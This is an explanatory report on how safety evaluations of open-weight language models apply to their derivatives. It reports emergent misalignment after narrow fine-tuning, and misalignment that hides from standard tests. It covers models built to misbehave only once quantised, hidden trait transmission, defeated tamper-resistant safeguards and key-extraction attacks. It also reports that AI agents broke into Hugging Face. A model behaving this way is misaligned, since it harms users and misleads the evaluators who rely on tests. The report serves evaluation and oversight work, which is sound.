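All 11 modified copies in the audit scored lower than the original on general knowledge and reasoning, by about 9 points on average. Eight got worse at refusing harmful requests, and three got better. These counts leave out a Llama model without instruction training, which Han and Takahashi included in their averages. A copy's name or purpose was a poor guide to its safeguards. For example, the safeguards of Sushi-Coder, a programming model, weakened far more than those of the copy called hh_harmful. Han and Takahashi deliberately chose varied,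 well-documented models, so the averages may not be typical, but the results show how much copies of one base model can differ.

The fall in general ability is mildly reassuring. If the base model is too weak to be dangerous, most of its fine-tuned copies probably are too. This doesn't hold for a copy trained on the dangerous subject itself, because a specialised skill can improve while general scores fall.

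### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on one subject can also change behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues instead presented the same code as material for a security course, the harmful answers to unrelated questions largely disappeared. The model apparently learned from the intent that the examples implied, as well as from the code.

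Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and they have since produced it with many kinds of data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 narrow datasets, giving 104 copies, and tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons. They left out questions on the subject of the training data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained control copies on the same prompts with good answers, and these copies hardly changed. If *r* is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′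 the rate afterwards, their measure of the change is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is half of the largest possible rise, so Δ = 0.5. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. In six of the eight models, average scores on three capability benchmarks changed by less than two points, so an evaluator who reran only those benchmarks would have seen almost nothing wrong with most of these copies.

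The result for Qwen3.8-27B is less reassuring than it looks because Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and in this case left much of the model's unusual architecture untouched. A different method might have changed the model more.

Short tests can miss emergent misalignment. On average, copies trained on insecure code scored zero for misalignment on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues' work, although their rate of discriminatory answers had risen (Δ = 0.18). Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which attempts to remove the misalignment only hid it, so that models passed standard tests but misbehaved in particular contexts. Some of the damage may be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning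 could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Evaluators might use these predictions to choose which questions to repeat, but they would still need to ask them.

### Quantisation

Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 seems to change little that matters. Kaya's 8-bit copies of three small models worded most replies differently from the originals, and for between 3% and 10% of prompts, the reply changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse. But the changes went in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful replies barely moved. Kadadekar (2026) studied six small models in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* and found that 8-bit storage changed refusal rates by at most 2.6 percentage points.

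With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values, and the results are much less consistent. Kaya found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. But a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B was less safe than its original in a different test, where Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The copy produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.

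To find out why, Kaya added random errors of the same size to the original weights. On average these had almost no effect, while reversing the real rounding errors reversed the change in behaviour. The exact pattern of rounding therefore matters, and two copies with the same number of bits can behave differently. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found in *Chasing Shadows* that attacks trying to extract a secret key succeeded 15% of the time against one publicly available 4-bit version of CodeLlama 7B and 58% of the time against another. Attacks on the unquantised versions from the same two sources succeeded 18% and 19% of the time.

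Compression can weaken a model's safeguards without hurting its general performance. In nine of Kadadekar's 45 compressed copies, text quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of these nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. Refusals changed by at most 2.7 points with Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, and Kaya also found no shift with it. But Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after further checks.

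Compression can also reduce a model's abilities, especially if the model is very small. When Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compressed Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits in *Jagged Robustness*, its score on a coding test fell from 41% to 9%. The compressed model fulfilled 78% of unsafe requests, up from 57%, but 42% of its replies were incoherent, so many of those answers may have been useless to an attacker.

These experiments used models far smaller than the near-human ones that worry evaluators most. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites a finding that larger models behave more consistently across quantisation methods, so accidental damage may be milder in them. But damage can also be deliberate. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that were harmless at full precision and misbehaved once quantised. A clean test result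 for the original version of such a model would be badly misleading about the quantised one.

### Distillation, merging and new tools

A distilled model learns from its teacher only what the teacher's outputs contain, so a student trained only on answers to maths problems may learn the maths but none of the refusals. It may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the data, since Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that models can transmit behaviour through hidden signals in the text they generate. A student trained from scratch has no parent model to compare it with, and one built on an open-weight model may have gained abilities from its teacher that the base model lacked.

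Merged models have several parents. A common method starts from a shared base model with weights *B* and adds a fraction *λ*ᵢ of each parent's difference from it:

*W* = *B* + Σ *λ*ᵢ(*W*ᵢ − *B*).

Because the formula for merging models is simple, investigators can often work out afterwards what proportions were used. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, sampled the weights of a merged model and its parents and recovered the published proportions to within 0.011. But the proportions don't predict the merged model's behaviour, because a model's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights. If one parent refuses 90% of harmful requests and the other 10%, an equal merge won't necessarily refuse 50%. It could also combine one parent's knowledge of viruses with the other's willingness to help, and so be more dangerous than either.

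New tools reverse the usual pattern, because they make capability results go out of date while the weights stay the same. GPT-4 Turbo's score on a hacking test rose sharply with the Naptime scaffold, which shows how far off an old result can be. Settings can also change a model's behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

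### Testing only the difference

If most of a variant is the same as its parent, an evaluator can look for the difference instead of repeating every test. The cheapest method compares output probabilities. Some online services disclose the probabilities that a model gives to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the logarithms of the probabilities. They repeat this several times, because the numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model is the same. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average values for token *i* in the two sets of samples, and *k* is the number of tokens, the measured difference is

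*S* = (1/*k*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

They then mix the samples, split them at random many times and count how often a random split gives a difference as large as the one between the original samples. If this rarely happens, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find the smallest change to a model they could detect. It makes 58 graded variants of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, removing some of its weights or adding random noise. Across five models, their detection method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a 100-question algebra test. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but light LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, against $332 for the algebra test. The researchers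 also monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

The method can't tell whether a change is dangerous. New server software or one harmless training step can shift the probabilities, and a small shift doesn't prove that a model is safe. When Kaya added only half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama, the probabilities it gave to ordinary text barely moved, but it complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 percentage points less often. The change happened to make Llama more cautious, but one that shifts the probabilities just as little could make another model less cautious.

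Comparing full answers gives more information. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes AI agents that write their own prompts to search for differences between two models, because a fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences.

With white-box access, researchers can also use *model diffing*, which compares the patterns of activity inside two models as they read the same text. One tool for this is a *crosscoder*, a small network that learns to describe both models' activity in terms of features they share and features found in only one of them. Researchers then try to interpret the features that differ. As *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out, model diffing can reveal changes nobody thought to test for, and it has helped explain emergent misalignment.

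*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders often lack the sensitivity to find the subtle effects of narrow fine-tuning. Even when a feature appears in a fine-tuned model, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, it can be hard to tell whether the fine-tuning put it there. Internal measures can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Kadadekar measured the direction in a model's internal activity that largely controls refusal. It was almost identical in the original model and its compressed copies, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match), even where refusals had fallen sharply.

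### Tests of ancestry

An evaluator can't use a parent model's test results without knowing which model is the parent. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, and nobody verifies the parents listed for the rest.

If both sets of weights are available, a statistical test can show whether two models share an origin. Rearranging the units within a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's outputs. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) make *T* rearranged copies of one model, then compare the original and each copy with the other model. If the two models had separate random starting points, the original should match no better than the copies. It would then match better than every copy by chance only about 1 time in *T* + 1, or 1% of the time with 99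 copies. A faster version of the test doesn't need the copies.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by rearranging the model's units, so Zhu and colleagues also built a version that is harder to defeat but gives less exact probabilities. Both tests detect shared weights, so they classify a distilled model with fresh weights as independent of its teacher.

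*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model was derived from another with only black-box access. The test gives both models the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test reports a match only if the agreement is significantly higher than with each of a set of control models. On benchmarks with over 600 models, it found 80–90% of the true derivatives, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct.

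The missed derivatives would lead an evaluator to do some unnecessary testing. The false matches are worse, because 5–10% of the reported derivatives would be given the test results of an unrelated model. Even a correct match shows only where a model came from. The copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code did descend from GPT-4o, but it behaved very differently.

### When an inherited result is reasonable

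A parent model's result is most likely to hold for its variants when the parent failed a capability test by a wide margin, with its safeguards switched off and evaluators trying hard to elicit the capability. If a model without safeguards can't help anyone make a weapon, a copy that loses its refusals probably can't either. This saves a lot of testing, because evaluators can rule out that danger without knowing how each copy's safeguards have changed. If the parent was dangerous and acceptable only because of its safeguards, every copy with altered weights needs new safeguard tests.

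Those tests can be fairly cheap if the parent and the copy answer the same prompts. In Kaya's comparison on 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama complied with *b* = 54 that its 4-bit copy didn't, and the copy complied with *c* = 13 that the original didn't. With *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

or about 2 percentage points here, which gives a 95% margin of error of 3.9 points. With a separate set of 400 prompts for each model, the margin would be about 6.7 points, and the evaluator would need three times as many prompts to match the paired test. The parent's answers can also serve for every later copy. At a cent a question, each copy would then cost about $4 to run.

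Finding no significant difference between a parent model and its variant isn't enough, because a small test can easily miss a large change. Kaya counted two models as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay within 5 points of zero, which is similar to how drug regulators assess generic medicines. For Llama in the test with a compliant opening, Kaya's own labels gave a difference of only 0.7 points, but the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, too wide to establish equivalence. A 5-point margin would itself be far too wide for tests of whether a model helps with weapons.

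Small changes can also add up. If each generation of variants refuses 4 percentage points less often than the last, every variant passes a test that allows a 5-point drop from its immediate parent, but the fifth generation refuses 20 points less often than the original. Evaluators should therefore compare each variant with its most recent ancestor that had a full evaluation.

A model trained from scratch has no parent model. A similar design or similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that another model's test results apply to it, given how differently the models in Domingues and colleagues' experiments responded to the same training data. A shared name isn't enough either, since Evertz and colleagues' attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one date-stamped version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against the next.

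The table gives a reasonable policy for each kind of change, assuming the parent had a full evaluation and was well below the threshold.

| Change | Capability results | Behaviour and safeguard results |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantisation | Inherit | Short paired test |
| 4-bit quantisation or lower | Inherit as an upper limit | Paired test of each build |
| Fine-tuning on a harmless subject | Inherit, with a screening test | New tests, including unrelated subjects |
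| Fine-tuning on a dangerous subject | Full evaluation | Full evaluation |
| Merging | Screening test for each danger | New tests |
| Distillation into fresh weights | Full evaluation | Full evaluation |
| New tools or scaffold | New agent tasks | New tests with the tools in place |
| Training from scratch | Full evaluation | Full evaluation |

If the parent was close to a threshold, even a modest gain could take a variant over it, so the capability results in the first three rows would need new tests as well. The policy also depends on knowing how the developer modified the parent. An ancestry test can confirm the parent, but it can't rule out that the variant was trained on a few hundred examples about pathogens or built to misbehave once quantised. If the developer of a capable model won't disclose its changes, a full evaluation is safer.

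## Derivatives of open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, so a regulator can make further testing a condition of keeping it available. This doesn't work once anyone can download the weights, because deleting the original file doesn't affect existing copies. Anyone with a copy can also modify it and post the result under a new name, and the original developer may never hear about it. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* that a developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, limit or revoke their access, update the safeguards or retire the model.

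One decision can therefore cover every copy only before publication. After that, a law could forbid people to share untested derivatives, but someone would have to find and test them.

### Family trees

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. They drew family trees from the parent models that uploaders had recorded, linking each base model to its fine-tuned, quantised and merged copies and to its *adapters*, which are small sets of added weights.

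One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tuned models. The other 128 derivatives all descended from two of the fine-tuned models.

Laufer and colleagues found that quantised copies are generally much less likely than fine-tuned ones to have descendants. A fault in a quantised copy therefore tends to affect only the people who use that copy, while a fine-tuned model with weakened safeguards may pass that weakness on to dozens of other models. An evaluator who could test only three models in the Granite family should probably choose the base model and the two children with descendants.

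Information gets lost from one generation to the next. On average, a parent model's description page is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have a description that was at least partly generated automatically. The licence also changes in about 15% of parent-child pairs. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include Google's terms, which restrict some uses. When a Gemma derivative's licence changes, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. According to the conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, changes like this often violate the original licence. A developer who used a licence to require safety tests could expect many people to ignore the requirement.

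Derivatives of other derivatives get only a small share of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

### What it would cost to test them all

Alibaba's Qwen has the largest family of derivatives. In its summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day since January. By the autumn report there were more than 170,000, according to a Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Broader definitions give higher counts. Hugging Face (2026) had already found over 200,000 models in the spring when it included everything with a Qwen tag, and Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

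At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's prices, the automated agent tests cost about $35,600 a model with eight repeats. Running them on 200 Qwen derivatives a day would cost $7.1 million a day, or about $2.6 billion a year, and Qwen is only one family. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* says the number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August, or about 2,500 a day. Testing 2,500 models a day would cost about $32 billion a year.

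These sums exaggerate the problem, because many derivatives are the same model in a different file format. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. If Qwen's derivative total includes all of them, they make up nearly a fifth of it. Conversions also seem to be the fastest-growing group. The number of GGUF repositories on Hugging Face grew by 464% in seven months, compared with 16% for repositories that use Transformers, a standard library for running and training models. A conversion often stores the weights less precisely, so it may need a short safeguard test, but it rarely needs a full evaluation. Qwen published only 54 of the conversions, so its tests probably cover very few of them.

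Many other derivatives are too small to be dangerous. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%. These are shares of downloads, not of models, but most derivatives are probably small too, since few people have the hardware to fine-tune a very large model.

The number of important models is much lower than the total. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) focuses on about 1,500 open models that underlie the rest. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a hand-picked list of important open-weight models, includes 817 from 270 organisations. The table shows how much the cost depends on which models get the automated tests.

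| Models that get the full automated tests | Cost |
|---|---|
| Every new public model on Hugging Face | $32 billion a year |
| Every new Qwen derivative | $2.6 billion a year |
| The 5% of new Qwen derivatives that a $100 screen flags | $137 million a year |
| The same, but screening only derivatives of base models near a threshold | $14 million a year |
| Every model on Interconnects' list | $29 million once |

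The fourth row uses an invented share, that one Qwen derivative in ten has a base model near a threshold. This share would rise as training became cheaper. The table also leaves out expert work, which is harder to buy. At AISI's average of about 15 systems a year, testing the 817 models on Interconnects' list would take more than 50 years.

### Popular models and dangerous models

Testers could also choose models by popularity, because downloads are concentrated. According to the summer report, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. In the spring, Hugging Face found that the top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Testing those 200 would cost about $7 million. Covering 99.2% of downloads would take about 44,000 tests and cost about $1.6 billion.

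For ordinary harm, such as bad medical advice or faulty code, testing a few hundred popular models is a good use of effort. But download counts need correction before an evaluator uses them. One of the most downloaded models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, but it turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare them and can't give medical advice. Some users download the same file repeatedly, and AI World notes that larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 are very popular when each user is counted only once. A company can also download a model once and serve it to millions of people. An evaluator should therefore count unique users, leave out models that can't cause the harm in question, and ask hosting companies which models they run.

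Focusing tests on the most popular derivatives still does little against deliberate misuse. An attacker can pick one of the more than 2.5 million models on Hugging Face with fewer than 200 downloads, or make a derivative and never upload it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 of computing. To know what an attacker could run privately, evaluators have to find out how dangerous the base model could become, because even perfect testing of every public derivative wouldn't cover those that were never uploaded.

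### Testing a base model at its worst

OpenAI tried to do this before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power might, and then compared the results with other models.

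Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. Gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This kind of test can replace a huge number of others. Let *D*(*B*) be all the derivatives that someone could make from a base model with a budget of *B*, let *C*(*m*) be the dangerous capability of derivative *m*, and let *T* be the threshold. If

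max *C*(*m*) < *T*, taken over every *m* in *D*(*B*),

then nobody with that budget can make a derivative that reaches the threshold, and evaluators don't need to test each one for that danger. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of the base model says little about its derivatives, but that is true mainly of safeguards.

But evaluators can't measure the maximum directly. They know only the best result they got, so they need a wide margin between that result and the threshold.

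The margin also has to allow for improvements in attackers' methods, because the weights stay public. If the cost of fine-tuning falls 4.47-fold a year, as in the earlier example of training costs, an attacker with $100,000 could in three years do fine-tuning that costs about $9 million today. The attacker might also have better tools, or a newer model to merge with the old one. If OpenAI finds a year later that it underestimated the danger of gpt-oss, it can't add safeguards or withdraw the model the way the developer of a closed model could.

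Comparing a model with other open-weight models has a different weakness. Small increases can add up from one release to the next, just as they can when evaluators compare each variant only with its immediate parent. A fixed threshold prevents this drift, so OpenAI's two comparisons are more convincing together than the second would be alone.

Worst-case testing also requires expertise that many developers lack. OpenAI could use its own researchers and training systems, but many of the 270 organisations on Interconnects' list would probably need outside help. Cheaper training would lengthen that list. The method greatly reduces the testing that derivatives need, but each capable new base model still needs weeks of skilled work.

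### Filtering data and hardening weights

If a worst-case test shows that a model could become dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private or try to make the model harder to misuse, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtered out text related to biological threats. They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed to see whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge.

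The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text. That was more than ten times better than existing post-training methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against attackers who can't find the information themselves.

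Filtering pre-training data may work less well for larger models, because they can work out more of the removed information from ordinary science. It is probably also less suited to preventing hacking, which relies on the same knowledge as normal programming. A developer has to decide to filter before pre-training, so a bad test result just before release comes too late unless the developer is willing to train the model again.

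Another approach is to harden the weights by training the model so that later fine-tuning fails to restore a dangerous ability. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-examined this method and another, found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat the safeguards, and warned that it is easy to overestimate how durable such defences are.

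Attackers have a large advantage because they can try as many methods as they like on their own copy of the weights, in private and for years, and the developer can't repair that copy if a method works. Hardening may still stop people with little skill or patience. For now, evaluators shouldn't treat a hardened model as safe if it would be dangerous without the hardening.

### Staged release

A developer can also offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. The developer can then see how people misuse the model while there is still time to change the safeguards or cancel the release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February and ending with the largest in November.

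Waiting helps less when other developers are close behind. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so if a developer holds back its weights for six months, someone else may publish an equally capable model first. A delay is most useful when the model is well ahead of its open-weight rivals and evaluators have a definite plan for the extra time.

Some developers share weights only with approved users, but a single leak can make the weights available to anyone. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them publicly within about two weeks.

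Toh and Jain, who write for the advocacy group SAFE AI Foundation, propose permanent limits on access. Anyone could download models meant for teaching. Researchers and businesses might have to register to use stronger ones. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and they could not download the weights. A regulator would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, possible consequences in its field, and purpose and safety record. Access would depend on the most serious of the four ratings.

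The ratings would give a regulator a clear reason to test before publication. But the plan would need wide international agreement, because people anywhere can download a model published in one country. Chinese developers released the largest open-weight model in almost every month of early 2026, according to the AI Wire, so American or European restrictions alone would leave many capable models available.

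### Checks by hosting platforms

Most people get derivatives from a few websites, which could check models at upload. Hugging Face already scans files for malware. These scans can catch files that attack the user's computer, but not models that give effective advice on attacking other computers. theCUBE Research recommends that platforms add digital signatures, reproducible builds and behavioural tests.

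A platform could begin with ancestry tests, since most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. It could then compare a derivative's safeguards with its parent's for about $4, or screen its general ability for about $100. At 2,500 new models a day, the safeguard tests would cost about $3.7 million a year and the screening about $91 million. If the platform screened only models that reached 200 downloads, it would skip about 86% of models and spend about $13 million a year. It should still screen some models immediately, such as derivatives of very capable base models and models advertised as lacking safeguards, because an attacker could be among the first 200 people to download them.

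Someone whose model fails a platform's check can post it on another website, and the platform can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. Private derivatives never reach a platform. Checks would still catch careless developers and make dangerous models harder to find for people who can't make their own, but they would hardly hinder a skilled attacker.

### The argument over open release

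Because all these measures have gaps, some people want developers to keep the most capable weights private. Supporters of open release reply that published weights let many more people look for faults. For example, most of the research on how fine-tuning and compression weaken safeguards used open-weight models. However, the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone aren't enough to study a system if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

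Open weights can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. According to the AI Wire, they finished it with a quantised copy of GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, presents the investigation as an argument for openness. The argument is fair, although an attacker could also use the same model without anyone's permission.

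Open models also reach people whom commercial developers neglect. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. These examples don't require the most capable models, so restrictions that applied only near a danger threshold would not affect them. Toh and Jain also want small models to stay open for this reason.

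The main argument against releasing the most capable weights is that developers can't take them back, whereas those who wait can still publish later. The US government has so far decided against restrictions. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify them, but recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and respond. Mozilla reports that Washington debated and rejected a ban in the summer of 2026.

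How long a developer should delay a release depends on the size of the possible harm and on what others are likely to release. Suppose four more months of testing would cost users $200 million in lost benefits, there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, and the extra tests would reveal the danger half the time. The delay then has a 0.5% chance of preventing the harm, so it is worthwhile if the harm would cost more than $40 billion. If there were a 75% chance that another developer would soon publish an equally dangerous model anyway, the threshold would rise to $160 billion.

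These numbers are invented, but COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, so a pandemic could easily cost more than either total. A wave of online fraud probably wouldn't cost that much. The case for delay is therefore strongest for a model that could help cause a catastrophe and is clearly ahead of every other open-weight model. It is much weaker if many other models are as capable.

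## Rules that decide when a new version must be tested

Nobody can give every new model a full evaluation, so governments and developers need rules that pick out the ones to test. Such a rule has a trigger that selects some new models and updates for testing, and exemptions that excuse a few of those. If cheaper training led to ten times as many models and updates, the number selected might rise tenfold or hardly at all, depending on what the trigger measures.

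### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act starts from a model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's guidelines on the Act (2025) generally treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. According to The Stack, Epoch AI has identified at least 201 models that used this much compute and another 126 that may have. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise the training data, but crossing this threshold doesn't oblige developers to test for serious dangers.

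Testing duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times higher. The law presumes that a model above this threshold is among the most capable and carries "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Notice can be due before training begins, because developers reserve computing capacity in advance. A developer can argue that its model is much less capable than expected from its training compute, but it can't get an exemption by citing safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

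Developers must assess the dangers of any model with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary process for doing this. Before release, developers who sign up list the possible dangers, evaluate the model for each one, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

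### Updates, similar models and modified copies

The Commission treats a model as the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main pre-training run, including distillation, quantisation and merging. An update therefore doesn't automatically need a new assessment. Under the code, the developer must repeat the assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its original case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer could be grounds if they materially change what the model can do. So could a serious incident, or a better test method that casts doubt on the old results. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the updated model.

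This trigger is broad enough to cover a new scaffold, which can greatly change a model's hacking ability without altering its weights. But the developer decides which changes are material and when to run the lighter, automated tests that the code requires between full assessments. The only fixed interval applies to a developer's most capable models, which need an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

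The code also exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. To qualify for this exemption on a particular danger, a new model must meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially add to the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially add to the risk. The final code has no separate category for models derived from a safe one, so they must meet the same conditions.

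A developer that uses the exemption doesn't need outside evaluators before release and doesn't have to give them free access afterwards, but it still has to do its own assessment and report the results. The exemption saves outside evaluators' scarce time. It is risky because safeguards can weaken while benchmark scores barely change, as experiments with fine-tuned and compressed models have shown, so the developer's own safeguard tests have to catch the problem.

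New developers would get little help from this exemption. The reference model must have been through the full process or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, and the developer must know it in detail. Established companies have their own earlier models to compare with, but a newcomer that trains a model from scratch has none and can't use a rival's closed model without access to the weights. If the tenfold rise came from new companies, most of their models that met the compute threshold would need outside evaluators.

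Different rules apply when someone modifies another developer's model. The European Commission's guidelines generally make the modifier responsible for the result only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original carries systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers who exceed these limits as exceptional.

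Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to continue training on more than five trillion tokens to become responsible. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses three million tokens, less than a millionth of that. Yet a dataset of that size was enough to make GPT-4o give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

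The EU addresses smaller modifications through the original developer. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger changes, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The code also requires safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. In effect, the rule replaces tests of thousands of derivatives with a worst-case test of the base model, much like the one OpenAI ran for gpt-oss. This is a sensible way to reduce testing, but it works only if the base model's developer is also required to test.

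### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If six of them could check one model thoroughly in four weeks, the whole unit could check 78 models a year, provided it worked on nothing else.

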